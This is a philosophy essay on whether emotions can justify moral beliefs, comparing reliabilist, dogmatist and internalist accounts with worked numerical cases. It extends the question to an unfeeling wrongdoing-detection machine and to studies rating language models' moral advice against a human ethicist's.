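Hutton points out that Amina's embarrassment is no more reliable than her other emotions, since both are right 80 percent of the time. This understates how hard her achievement is. Only 20 percent of her emotions are unfitting, so for 80 percent of her embarrassment to be deserved, she has to be good at telling unfitting emotions from fitting ones. She is embarrassed by 80 percent of her unfitting emotions and only 5 percent of her fitting ones.

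Suppose she is embarrassed by only 100 of the 200 unfitting emotions, and still by 40 of the fitting ones. She then forms 860 beliefs, of which 760 are true, or about 88 percent. That is better than 80 percent, but a gardener with the same record would get about one flower in nine wrong. Reliabilists don't say exactly how reliable a process must be, so it is unclear whether her beliefs would be justified.

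Doubt also has to catch errors that embarrassment misses. In the model, it catches 32 of the 40 unfitting emotions that embarrassment misses. But a person who isn't embarrassed by an emotion may be unlikely to doubt it either, especially if both reactions depend on the same upbringing. If doubt caught only 8 of the 40, Amina would form 32 false beliefs instead of 8, and her reliability would be about 96 percent, hardly better than with embarrassment alone.

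Embarrassment can even make a person's moral beliefs less reliable. A woman who has learned that anger is unfeminine may be embarrassed mainly when she stands up for herself, which is often when her anger is fitting. Suppose she is embarrassed by 200 of her 800 fitting emotions and only 20 of her 200 unfitting ones. If she ignored her embarrassment, 80 percent of her beliefs would be true. If she suspends judgement each time she feels it, she forms 600 true beliefs and 180 false ones, and her reliability falls to about 77 percent. Hutton allows that some people's feelings about their emotions are misleading, but thinks that for many people they are a useful guide.

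### Moods, beliefs and other people

Hutton describes several other warnings, including a mood that makes no sense to the person in it. Lixin feels ill at ease while backpacking abroad, and he knows it is because people there have mugged him, cheated him and been rude to him. If these events are typical of the place, his mood makes him suspicious when suspicion is more likely to be fitting. Someone who is irritable because a neighbour's lawnmower has been whining all morning has no such reason to expect people to behave badly, and should be slower to trust their indignation. This warning depends on people noticing where their mood comes from, which the angry espresso drinker probably would not.

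A conflict with existing beliefs is also a warning that indignation may be unfitting. A person may be indignant about one act while seeing no relevant difference between it and another act that they consider harmless. Or they may already suspect that they are biased against a group that the person who annoyed them belongs to. Using moral beliefs as a check may seem circular if those beliefs came from earlier emotions. Hutton answers that the beliefs only have to conflict with unfitting emotions more often than with fitting ones. A moderately accurate set of beliefs can then filter new emotions and produce more accurate beliefs, which can filter later emotions. By the same reasoning, people who start with a thoroughly mistaken moral outlook may get worse, because they will dismiss the emotions that could have corrected it.

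Other people can also provide warnings. If two people each have an independent 95 percent chance of noticing a warning when one of them has an unfitting emotion, the chance that at least one of them notices is 99.75 percent. But friends often have similar backgrounds and opinions, and if the second person misses everything that the first one misses, the chance stays at 95 percent. Hutton connects this idea with the consciousness-raising groups of the 1960s, in which women shared their feelings to learn from them. Raquel might have benefited from such a group, since her friends' reactions would have been a misleading warning against her anger.

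### Which process is Amina using?

Suppose that Ben has the same emotions as Amina, and the same feelings of embarrassment, but ignores the embarrassment. One day a colleague makes a sexist remark. Both get indignant, neither is embarrassed, and both conclude that the remark was offensive. According to Hutton, people who don't regularly respond to warnings like embarrassment can't get moral knowledge from their emotions. So Amina can know from her indignation that the remark was offensive, but Ben can't.

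A critic could object that Ben's belief also belongs to a reliable group. Ben believes whatever his emotions suggest, and he is right 80 percent of the time. But when his emotions don't embarrass him, he is right 95 percent of the time, just like Amina. The critic could ask why we should judge this belief by the lower figure.

This is an instance of the generality problem for reliabilism. A single event has no success rate, so reliabilists have to judge it as an example of a type of process. Ben's belief results from trusting emotion, from trusting indignation and from trusting indignation when free of doubt. Suppose these types produce true beliefs 80, 60 and 95 percent of the time, respectively. Whether his belief is justified may then depend on which type we choose. If we define each type so narrowly that it covers only one belief, it is either 100 or 0 percent reliable, and a belief is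 justified if and only if it is true. Conee and Feldman called reliabilism "radically incomplete" without a principled way to choose the type.

Harrison lists several proposals from general epistemology, including one that distinguishes processes by the algorithms they use. This would explain the difference between Amina and Ben. They are like two drivers who go through a green light, only one of whom would have stopped at a red one. Amina's way of forming beliefs includes a check, even when the check finds nothing. Ben's doesn't, so the 95 percent figure applies to a subset of his beliefs that he never picks out himself.

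But it isn't obvious from the proposal whether we should assess Amina's habit over all her emotions or only over her indignation. This matters in a case from Magalotti. Helena knows she is a hothead. She gets angry at a bus driver who arrives two minutes late in a snowstorm, at her two-year-old for spilling milk, and at elderly people who walk slowly in the supermarket. Then her philosophy department gives a prestigious chair to Felix instead of Joan. Helena, who has noticed the department treating men and women differently and thinks Joan's work is better, gets angry on Joan's behalf. Magalotti thinks Helena may use this anger as a reason for belief, even though she has evidence that her anger is unreliable.

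If so, knowing that one has a bad temper is not always a defeater. Magalotti takes this to favour inferentialism, the view that an emotion depends on the reasons behind it. Helena has good reasons for her anger in this case, though they may also support her belief without it. A reliabilist can instead say that her anger at unfair promotions is reliable even though her anger at late buses is not, but this explanation needs a principle for separating the two.

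### Competence with dogs and nothing else

Harrison looks for such a principle in virtue reliabilism, which assesses the believer's abilities as well as the reliability of the process. Ernest Sosa's version compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can hit the target, show the archer's skill, and hit the target because of that skill. A belief is justified if it comes from the believer's competence, and it is knowledge if it is true because of that competence. We test a competence under suitable conditions, so we don't judge people's driving by how they would do under water or after taking a hallucinogen.

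Hutton also uses Sosa's theory and regards Amina's habit as a competence of this kind. Harrison accepts most of Carter's theory of two emotional skills but asks how broad the first, the skill of having fitting emotions, has to be.

Harrison gives the example of a dog behaviourist who is very good at fearing dangerous dogs but bad at fearing anything else, and bad at every other emotion. Suppose she feels fear 100 times in a year, 20 of them because of a dog. If 19 of those 20 fears are fitting, but only 20 of the other 80 are, her fear as a whole is 39 percent reliable, while her fear of dogs is 95 percent reliable. If justification requires her to be skilled at all emotions, or even at all fear, then her fear of a snarling Alsatian doesn't justify her in believing that it is dangerous. Harrison thinks this is wrong, since we wouldn't refuse to trust a woman's excellent eyesight because she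 is hard of hearing.

Harrison concludes that emotional competence is specific to an emotion and a kind of situation, because people learn it that way. The behaviourist has spent years around dogs and become sensitive to the signs of aggression. Wine tasters similarly learn to recognise a merlot by its taste, and needn't be able to say how they do it. According to the learned emotional competence view, an emotion that presents something as having a certain value can immediately justify the corresponding belief if and only if:

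- the person has the emotion because they have emotionally learned that the thing has this value; and
- they form the belief on the basis of the emotion.

This also gives Harrison an answer to the generality problem. We should assess the behaviourist's fear over the kind of situation in which she learned to respond to danger, which includes aggressive dogs but not lifts or spiders. The boundary will not always be sharp. It is hard to say, for example, whether her competence extends to wolves. But the boundary depends on what she has learned, so we can't draw it wherever it gives the answer we want.

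Harrison supports the idea that such learning is narrow by citing an experiment in which Pollak and colleagues showed children faces that were gradually forming an expression. Physically abused children recognised anger earlier than other children did, but were no better at recognising other emotions. They weren't simply more inclined to answer "anger". This is good evidence that people can become sensitive to one kind of sign without becoming more perceptive in general. It is only indirect evidence for Harrison's view, because the experiment tested how children identified other people's emotions, not whether their own fear was fitting.

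The view also allows that some of a person's emotions can justify beliefs while others don't. Harrison describes a man from a racial minority whose colleagues keep mispronouncing his name. He has learned to recognise this as a sign of disrespect for his culture, so his indignation can justify his belief that the mispronunciation is offensive. He also feels guilty when he corrects them, but only because he has absorbed false beliefs about how he ought to behave, so his guilt doesn't justify believing that he has done something wrong.

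A critic could object that people also learn prejudice, often through years of exposure. Harrison replies that the biased interviewer hasn't become sensitive to anything that makes candidates duplicitous. Learning, in this sense, requires coming to respond to the features that give a thing its value. This requirement also excludes the interviewer whose bias is reliable only because of a recruitment agency.

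It is less clear why the competence has to be learned. The view implies that an inborn fear of snakes, even a perfectly good one, couldn't justify a belief about a snake. Harrison answers that people seem to be born with a tendency to learn this fear easily, not with the fear itself. That may be true, but if two people responded to the same features of snakes equally well, one through learning and the other from birth, it would seem odd that only the first was justified. Learning may matter mainly because it is how most people come to respond to the right features.

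### How close do the accounts come?

Hutton counts something as a warning only if the person can respond to it, which plausibly means they can pay attention to it. An accessibilist can therefore take embarrassment, doubt, puzzling moods and conflicting beliefs into account too. Emotional dogmatists can treat all of them as defeaters. Those who do will say that Amina is justified in exactly the 760 beliefs she forms when she responds to both kinds of warning, including the eight false ones. A reliabilist who considers 98.9 percent accuracy good enough will agree.

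Amina's justification can still be immediate, because she only has to be disposed to stop when she notices a warning. She doesn't have to believe that there are no warnings, or infer from their absence that her indignation is fitting.

The accounts disagree about people other than Amina. When Ben is indignant without being embarrassed, he is aware of nothing that counts against his belief, so a dogmatist has to say he is as well justified as Amina. Another woman might be embarrassed at random, by a fifth of her fitting emotions and a fifth of her unfitting ones. If she conscientiously suspends judgement each time, she ends up with 640 true beliefs and 160 false ones. Her reliability is 80 percent, the same as if she had never felt embarrassed. A dogmatist will say that her remaining beliefs are as well justified as Amina's, because nothing in her perspective counts against them. For Hutton,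 it matters whether her embarrassment is actually correlated with unfitting emotions, and she may have no way to find this out by reflection. His theory is therefore still externalist, although it relies on things that people can notice.

Harrison's view is further from internalism. The dog behaviourist doesn't need to notice any warning, remember how she learned to read dogs or be able to name the signs she responds to. But she could also use Hutton's method. If she realised that her fear was useful only around dogs, she could suspend judgement whenever something else frightened her. Of the 100 beliefs she might have formed, she would form only 20, and 19 of those would be true.

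### A prejudice that gives no warning

The biased interviewer may not be embarrassed by the suspicion or doubt it. It may fit the interviewer's other beliefs, and the rest of the committee may share it. Hutton accepts that people whose unfitting emotions come with too few warnings can't get moral knowledge from their emotions, however carefully they attend to them. The same is true of people whose emotions are severely out of line with the moral truth. Hutton adds that this second group would probably include everyone if a theory such as act-utilitarianism, on which the right act is always the one with the best consequences, were correct.

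This answer covers people who make many errors without warning, but not someone with a single blind spot. Suppose the interviewer is otherwise just like Amina and forms 760 beliefs from emotions that come without a warning. Eight are false, all of them accusations against women candidates. The interviewer makes only two other accusations against women, both true. The habit is 98.9 percent reliable as a whole, but only 20 percent reliable in accusations against women. If we judge by the whole habit, the interviewer is justified in calling an honest woman duplicitous.

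Hutton could say that even the two true accusations aren't knowledge, because the interviewer's bias explains them, rather than the general reliability of the habit. But this leaves open whether they are justified. By Harrison's narrower test they aren't, since the interviewer has no learned competence at detecting duplicity in women, but emotional dogmatists can't give this answer.

The interviewer needs a warning from somewhere else, such as a comparison of past scores or an objection from a colleague who doesn't share the bias. Without one, the interviewer can check every suspicion for signs of embarrassment or doubt, find none, and become more confident each time.

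## A machine that detects wrongdoing without feeling: what each account says

Most of the people in these cases have feelings about what they judge, and even Nour could have felt uneasy at the dinner. To find out how much feeling matters to justification, suppose a large company uses a machine that has no emotions or other experiences. The machine reads reports of what employees have done and labels each act "wrong" or "permissible". It is right 95 percent of the time.

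Whether its verdicts can be justified depends on whether it believes them and what it can offer in their support. We can imagine three versions:

- The gauge has no beliefs. It converts a report into a verdict much as a thermometer converts heat into a reading.
- The hunch machine believes its verdicts but has no access to its grounds. A sealed component reads the reports and passes on only the verdicts, so the machine simply finds itself believing that an employee acted wrongly, as Norman the clairvoyant finds himself believing that the President is in New York.
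- The explainer believes its verdicts and can support them. It can name what made an act wrong, for example that a manager took credit for a junior colleague's work, or it can cite its own record of correct verdicts.

The hunch machine and the explainer are possible only if something without experiences can have beliefs. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that it can. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she uses this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but holding it doesn't feel like anything. Semler adds that the most popular theories of belief don't seem to require consciousness. Depending on the theory, to have a belief is to have an internal representation, to behave in a certain pattern, or to be in a state with the right causes and effects. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several recent arguments for the same conclusion,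 including Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that AI systems may have beliefs and desires without being conscious.

These arguments are about what is possible. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis from January 2025, Semler concluded that the AI systems of the time had no mental states, which would make them more like the gauge.

### What each account implies

The verdicts in this table are about whether the machine is justified in believing that an act was wrong. Philosophers wrote the main accounts of justification with people in mind, so every verdict is an inference from the accounts' definitions.

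| Account | Gauge | Hunch machine | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reliabilism | No | Yes, if its process is reliable enough and it has no defeater | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Emotional reliabilism | No | No justification from emotion | No justification from emotion |
| Emotional dogmatism | No | No justification from emotion | No justification from emotion |
| Access internalism | No | No | Yes, if access does not have to be felt |
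| Evidentialist reliabilism | No | No, unless the sealed component's states count as its evidence | Yes, if its evidence leads reliably to true verdicts |
| Agent reliabilism | No | Yes, if the detector is reliable and well integrated with its other beliefs | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Learned emotional competence | No | No justification from emotion | No justification from emotion |

None of these accounts gives the gauge any justification, because they are all about beliefs and the gauge has none. A later definition of Goldman's that Harrison uses covers propositional justification, the kind people can have for claims they don't yet believe, but it excludes the gauge too. On that definition, a claim is justified for someone if applying reliable processes they have to their total mental state would lead them to believe it, and the gauge has no mental state.

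### Reliable without emotion

Process reliabilism is the most favourable account for the hunch machine, because Goldman's theory doesn't require a feeling. If the machine also has beliefs about what the reports describe, his rule for reasoning requires those beliefs to be justified too. A convincing but false report could still give it a justified false belief that an employee acted wrongly. The machine would lose its justification if its designers falsely told it that its detector was broken and it ignored them, just as Jones loses his when he ignores his parents' story about his amnesia.

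Emotional reliabilism can't give the machine any justification, however accurate the machine is, because the theory concerns when an emotional experience can justify a belief, and the machine has no emotional experiences. But this doesn't imply that the machine is unjustified. Harrison assesses emotional reliabilism separately from general process reliabilism and doesn't treat one as following from the other. Someone who accepts both can say that the machine is justified by a reliable process that isn't emotional.

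Dogmatists can also allow for other sources of justification, since their theory gives only a sufficient condition. If the machine had experiences but no emotions, an act might still seem wrong to it in the way a mathematical claim can seem true, and a dogmatist could say that this justifies its belief that the act is wrong. But this machine has no experiences, so nothing seems true or wrong to it in the sense dogmatists mean.

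Deonna and Teroni mention theories that define emotions as ways of interpreting or registering values, not by how they feel. On such a theory, an unfeeling machine could perhaps have something like indignation, a state that responds to injustice, keeps the machine's attention on it and prepares the machine to protest. A reliabilist could then ask how often this state leads to true beliefs. But Harrison's definition would need rewording, because it requires an emotional experience, which Harrison takes to be felt.

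Harrison's own theory, the learned emotional competence view, would also be easy to adapt. Harrison bases it partly on Ronald de Sousa's account of how children learn which emotions are appropriate. Children respond instinctively to what de Sousa calls "paradigm scenarios" and come to associate the response with that kind of situation. Harrison thinks adults keep learning this way. A machine could learn from thousands of examples to connect certain kinds of act with the verdict "wrong", without any feeling in between. But it would still need to respond to what makes the acts wrong. If people who report real wrongs tend to write angrily, the machine might learn to detect angry writing instead. It could then be 95 percent accurate and still resemble the interviewer whose bias is reliable only because a recruitment agency sends dishonest women.

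Agent reliabilists would ask how well the sealed component fits with the rest of the machine. By Greco's standards, the hunch machine does badly if the component's verdicts stay fixed whatever else the machine learns. The reliability also has to come from the machine itself. If the company secretly employed people to read every report and correct the component's mistakes before the machine formed its beliefs, the machine would be like Tim, whose feelings a demon keeps accurate.

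People owe many of their abilities to their teachers, but a dog behaviourist's skill is her own once she can use it without her teacher's help. An engineer's past work on a machine seems more like teaching than like the demon's constant intervention. This is a reply to a critic who might say that any machine's accuracy belongs to the engineers who built it.

### Does access have to be felt?

Like Norman, the hunch machine fails to meet access internalists' requirements because it has no reason, from its own standpoint, to think that its verdicts are true. The explainer has such reasons, but a critic could deny that something without experiences has a standpoint or can be aware of anything.

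Semler distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and access conscious if its content is available to other systems, such as memory and reasoning. Philosophers illustrate the difference with an imaginary creature called a zombie, which functions exactly like a human being but has no experiences. If it touches a hot stove, it screams and pulls its hand away without feeling pain. The zombie has only access consciousness, and the same could be true of the explainer.

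If access internalists require only that a believer's grounds be available for reasoning and reporting, the explainer can be justified. If they require felt awareness, neither the explainer nor the zombie twin of a careful judge can be justified, even though the twin goes through all the right reasons. BonJour's complaint about Norman doesn't support the stricter requirement, because his complaint is that Norman has no reason to accept his belief, and a felt hunch without a reason would not obviously be any better. Dogmatists can explain why feeling should matter, since they hold that the feel of an experience is what justifies. But they must also answer Kriegel's question of why a feel should be evidence of anything.

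The explainer must also believe its verdicts because of the reasons it gives. If a sealed component produces the verdict and another component then makes up a plausible explanation, the explainer may have propositional but not doxastic justification.

Semler's account of what it takes to respond to moral reasons suggests a way to test this. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a quick route that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the possible injury, count it against the quick route, and be able to choose differently if the facts are different. If the explainer condemns a manager for taking credit for a colleague's work, it should withdraw the verdict on learning that the colleague had asked to stay anonymous. If it would condemn the manager anyway, the reason it gave probably didn't produce the verdict. Semler argues that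 none of these abilities requires consciousness.

Citing a machine's track record avoids the need to explain each verdict, but someone has to decide which past verdicts were correct. Tappolet (2024), in *Replies*, holds that people can find out whether something is admirable only through their own and other people's admiration, all of which could be mistaken. Tappolet compares this to checking a clock against other clocks that might also be wrong. If the same is true of wrongness, the track record of a machine without feelings still depends on human feelings.

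Suppose a panel of people marks the explainer's past verdicts. The panel is right on 90 percent of the acts, and the explainer agrees with it on 95 percent. The explainer's accuracy could then be anywhere from 85 percent, if it disagrees with the panel only when the panel is right, to 95 percent, if it disagrees only when the panel is wrong.

On Comesaña's general theory of evidentialist reliabilism, the explainer's verdicts would be justified if its reasons are evidence and forming verdicts from them is reliable. The emotional version that Harrison constructs requires an emotional experience, so none of these machines could have justification on it. Tappolet is sceptical of reliabilism and prefers a form of evidentialism on which signs of unreliability are defeaters. On this view, the hunch machine's accuracy would not justify its beliefs, because the machine has no evidence for them.

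Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge may suit the hunch machine better than a simple yes or no. Animal knowledge requires a belief that is true because of the believer's competence, while reflective knowledge also requires the right perspective on that competence. If the hunch machine's accuracy comes from its own competence, it could have animal knowledge that an act was wrong, but only the explainer could have reflective knowledge. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the dispute between reliabilists and internalists to AI, also holds that knowledge requires reliability and that reflective knowledge requires more than reliable information processing.

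### What 95 percent accuracy means

Reliabilists need to know how often the machine's beliefs are true, and a machine that is 95 percent accurate overall can be right much less often when it judges an act wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 acts are wrong, and that the machine is 95 percent accurate on wrong and permissible acts alike. It flags as wrong 95 of the 100 wrong acts and 45 of the 900 permissible ones. Only 95 of the 140 acts it flags, or 68 percent, are wrong. Of the 860 acts it judges permissible, 855 are permissible, which is more than 99 percent.

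The result depends heavily on how common wrong acts are:

| Wrong acts in every 1,000 | Wrong acts flagged | Permissible acts flagged | Share of flagged acts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |

The reliability of the machine's flags also depends on which mistakes it makes. If 100 of 1,000 acts are wrong, a machine that misclassifies 50 acts is 95 percent accurate, whichever acts those are. If every mistake is a missed wrong act, the machine flags 50 acts, all of them wrong. If every mistake is a permissible act flagged as wrong, it flags 150 acts, a third of them permissible. A machine that classified every act as permissible would be 90 percent accurate without detecting any wrongdoing.

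The generality problem arises again here, because the machine is right in 95 percent of all its verdicts but in 68 percent of its accusations. To decide whether it is justified in believing that an act was wrong, we have to choose which figure to use.

Competence-based theories face the same choice. The machine's equivalent of Carter's generative emotional skill could be its tendency to flag wrong acts (it flags 95 percent of them) or the tendency of the acts it flags to be wrong (68 percent are).

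One argument for the higher figure is that the machine's ability to tell wrong acts from permissible ones doesn't depend on how many wrong acts there are. If we moved it from a company where half the acts were wrong to one where a tenth were, the machine wouldn't change, so it may seem odd for its beliefs to become less justified. But reliabilists already accept that justification can depend on a believer's surroundings, as with the two newcomers whose offices use sneers differently.

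The 68 percent seems more relevant. In Goldman's theory, justification depends on the proportion of a process's beliefs that are true, and the machine's true beliefs about permissible acts do little to support its accusations. We wouldn't trust a smoke alarm whose alarms are usually false just because it is correctly silent on most nights. But Goldman gives no minimum figure, so it is unclear whether a process that gets almost one accusation in three wrong is reliable enough.

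The machine could improve by checking its accusations, as Amina does. Suppose a second check clears 40 of the 45 permissible acts it flagged, but mistakenly clears 5 of the 95 wrong acts. Of the remaining 95 accusations, 90 (about 95 percent) would be true.

The explainer's justification also depends on what it knows about its record. If it knows only that 95 percent of its verdicts are correct, it might reasonably be about 95 percent confident in each accusation. If it also knows that only a tenth of the acts it judges are wrong, and that it is equally accurate about wrong acts and permissible ones, it should be about 68 percent confident. If it ignored how few of the acts are wrong, it would make the same mistake as Pettigrew's jurors, who forget how many innocent people a DNA test would match.

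### The person who relies on the machine

Maya works in the company's complaints office. The gauge flags something an employee called Tom did, and she comes to believe he acted wrongly. Her belief can be justified even though the gauge has no beliefs, just as a thermometer reading can justify someone's belief that it is cold outside.

Some philosophers who apply reliabilism to AI focus mainly on people like Maya. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek introduced computational reliabilism, which extends Goldman's theory to beliefs people form with the help of simulations, algorithms and AI systems. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains that, on this theory, a reliable computational process gives its user defeasible reasons to consider its outputs when deliberating and acting. The paper discusses several indicators of reliability, including how experts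 and the public come to accept or reject a system, and adds complementarity, which is when a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. Computational reliabilism is a theory of the user's justification and doesn't imply that the system is justified in anything.

Maya can have more or less justification for her belief than the machine has. If she has seen good test results for the gauge, both reliabilists and internalists can say that she has some justification, even though the gauge has none. If she is using the explainer and a colleague she trusts has falsely told her that it is faulty, she has a defeater that the explainer lacks, so it may be justified in believing that Tom acted wrongly when she is not. If she knows nothing about the machine, simple reliabilists may still count her as justified because she relies on a reliable source, but internalists would compare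 her to Jimmy, who believes whatever he reads in anonymous letters.

Maya may be justified in believing that Tom acted wrongly, but it could still be wrong for her to let the machine decide whether to dismiss him. In the thesis, Semler argues that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even if their outputs are reliable and accurate, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. Someone could accept this objection to delegating decisions and still think that accurate machines can help people form justified beliefs.

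### Does believing that an act is wrong take emotion?

The table assumes that the hunch machine and the explainer can believe that an act is wrong, which requires having the concept of wrongness. If only something that has felt emotions can have that concept, both machines have at most beliefs about something else, such as which acts people condemn. Then even process reliabilists could not say that the machines have justified beliefs about right and wrong.

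Many neo-sentimentalists hold that emotions are essential to understanding value concepts. On their view, to understand that a gesture is offensive is to understand that it makes anger appropriate. Deonna and Teroni explain one version of this claim by comparing value concepts with colour concepts. Sighted people understand the concept of red through their visual experiences of red things. Someone born blind may have an indirect grasp of colours but, on this view, doesn't fully understand "red". Similarly, someone who could never feel anger wouldn't fully understand "offensive".

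In Peter Goldie's example, a man knows that some ice is dangerous, then slips on it and becomes afraid. Goldie thought that the man now thinks of the danger in a new way, rather than having the same thought with a feeling added. If Goldie is right, an unfeeling machine could know exactly when ice will break and still not fully appreciate what it means to call the ice dangerous.

On another version of neo-sentimentalism, emotions matter because of how they direct attention and prepare people to act. The concept of a threat is then the concept of something that merits the kind of attention and avoidance involved in fear. An unfeeling machine may meet this version's requirements more easily, since it could concentrate on a threat and avoid it without feeling afraid. Deonna and Teroni don't draw this conclusion, and they think someone without emotions would have great difficulty developing a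 rich range of value concepts.

Raffaele Rodogno used a comparison with colour to argue that robots without emotions can't fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness. He imagined a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But Rodogno thought she couldn't grasp certain connections between colours and states of mind, such as calmness, because those connections depend on what the colours look like. In his view, moral emotions likewise let people grasp parts of morality that they couldn't grasp otherwise.

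Semler has three replies. First, the objection sets the standard for having a concept too high. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns something new when she first sees red, but Semler says they assume she already has the concept of red. Second, the blind woman can learn that blue makes people calm, and she might work out that red evokes anger because people associate it with fire and blood. Third, we shouldn't assume that something without emotions would misuse the concept of wrongness, since a zombie would use it exactly as people do.

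The zombie example is persuasive only if having a concept means using it well, which is roughly how Semler defines having one. Rodogno could say that the zombie uses the word "wrong" correctly without grasping what it means. He could also say that Mary has one concept of red in her room and gets another, of what red looks like, when she leaves. The question would then be whether the concept of wrongness is more like the first or the second.

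Semler thinks that having a concept takes more than applying the right label. A system may also need to be able to recombine its concepts, so that if it can think dogs are cute and cats are scary, it can also think cats are cute. It should also be able to tell moral rules from conventional ones. If the company's machine couldn't distinguish stealing from breaking the dress code, we would have reason to doubt that it had the concept of wrongness, however often its verdicts were correct.

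The comparison with colour gives more support to the view that the machine can have justified moral beliefs than the comparison's defenders may have intended. If the blind woman's device indicates that a tomato is red, and she knows that the device is accurate, she seems justified in believing it. She may not fully understand redness, but her belief about it is true and she has a good reason to hold it. If the machine is in a similar position, its lack of emotion doesn't prevent its moral beliefs from being justified.

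Detecting wrongs may differ from detecting colours, however. Engineers can build the blind woman's device because they can measure light without relying on anyone's experience of colour. Wrong acts have few ordinary features in common, so no similar measurement can identify them. If people recognise wrong acts only through emotion, the machine's designers would have to rely on human feelings to teach it which acts are wrong. Emotion would then be indispensable to the community the machine learned from, but not to the machine itself. Similarly, blind people can talk and think about red partly because they share a language with people who see it.

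Another argument against the idea that an unfeeling machine could have moral beliefs comes from motivational internalism, which is separate from internalism about justification. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that stealing is wrong must be at least slightly motivated not to steal. If motivation required feeling, an unfeeling machine couldn't sincerely make this judgement. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that an AI without feelings or desires could still commit itself to a course of action because of its moral judgements, even if those judgements didn't motivate it by themselves. Semler's reply, which is more useful to a motivational internalist, draws on a popular theory that desires are states that combine with beliefs to produce action. On this theory, a machine could want other people to do well without feeling anything.

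### Understanding why an act is wrong

A machine could be justified in believing that an act is wrong without understanding why. Semler explains moral understanding through a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why it was wrong for the manager to take credit for a colleague's work can do the following:

- follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong, and explain it in their own words;
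- conclude that it was wrong when told what the manager did, and give the right explanation when told that it was wrong; and
- do the same for similar cases, such as a student who copies a friend's essay.

Semler argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness. The explainer could have them all, at least if it can name the features that make acts wrong and doesn't just cite its record. The hunch machine could learn to follow other people's explanations, but it can't explain its own verdicts.

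Paulina Sliwa objects that definitions like Hills's confuse having moral understanding with being able to put it into words. She thinks moral understanding consists in knowing right from wrong, which people can do without being able to say why something is wrong. On her view, if the hunch machine's reliable beliefs were knowledge, it might have some moral understanding. Sliwa also thinks emotions give people a fuller grasp of what makes acts wrong, but she allows that there are other ways to get moral understanding. Semler concludes that an unfeeling agent could use those other ways, though its understanding might be less rich.

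Some philosophers think moral understanding requires affective empathy (feeling what others feel) as well as cognitive empathy (knowing what they feel). Elisa Aaltola supports this by comparing psychopaths, who are good at cognitive empathy but poor at affective empathy, with autistic people, who show the reverse pattern. Semler replies that psychopaths might understand morality but not care about it. Many also have problems with rational self-control, which could explain their behaviour instead. So the comparison doesn't show that a machine with only cognitive empathy would fail to understand why cruelty is wrong.

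Carissa Véliz makes the more modest claim that a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though not experience of every kind of pain. Semler answers that people often understand the moral importance of things they have never experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally, and why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what its pain is like. Having been sad, meanwhile, isn't enough to understand what depression is like.

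These examples don't refute Véliz, because everyone in them has felt some pain. A person who has burned a hand may be relying on that experience when thinking about the octopus, even if the octopus feels something very different. Semler admits that the examples leave this possibility open and that the case for moral understanding without consciousness is partly speculative. But Semler argues that defenders of Véliz's view have to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt one kind of pain should help someone understand so much else.

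Brady holds that emotions prompt a search for reasons. This search can also lead to understanding. Deonna and Teroni describe someone who wakes up after a party with a growing sense of shame, goes over everything they said the night before, and realises that they made a fool of themselves. A machine could do this without shame if its designers programmed it to review any conversation that ended badly.

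How much the dispute about understanding matters to justification depends on which account of justification is right. Deonna and Teroni point out that externalists regard justification and understanding as very different, because in their view justification depends only on reliability, whereas understanding requires a perspective on one's own emotions and how they arise. A reliabilist can therefore accept that the hunch machine understands nothing about wrongness and still say that its beliefs are justified. Internalists see justification as closer to understanding, because they think it already depends on the believer's perspective. An internalist who agreed with Véliz might conclude that the explainer's beliefs are less justified because it can recite the reasons why an act was wrong without appreciating their force.

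## Language models as moral judges: accuracy, stated reasons and feeling

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can judge an act wrong and then explain the judgement in fluent prose. They resemble the explainer on the surface. We supposed that the explainer was right 95 percent of the time and that its reasons produced its verdicts, but researchers have to find out whether either is true of real models.

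### When people prefer a model's advice

The best-known comparison is *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, which Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray published in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the paper's two studies as they stood before journal publication. In the first, 501 American adults rated GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's.

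In the second study, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, gave advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Nine hundred people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

A team at the Wharton School ran a similar comparison with 20 of Appiah's columns and an older model, GPT-4. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* explains that they showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that differences in style would not decide the result. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the judges were four pastors, a rabbi, 13 academics, 69 MBA students and 100 people from an online platform. According to Penn Today, random participants preferred the model's advice 59.6 percent of the time, and experienced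 professionals could not tell which advice was more useful.

Style may explain some results of this kind. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without telling the raters which were which. The raters scored GPT-4's evaluations higher, and a reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that this was because of the way the model wrote. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, although Dillion and colleagues thought this was only part of the explanation.

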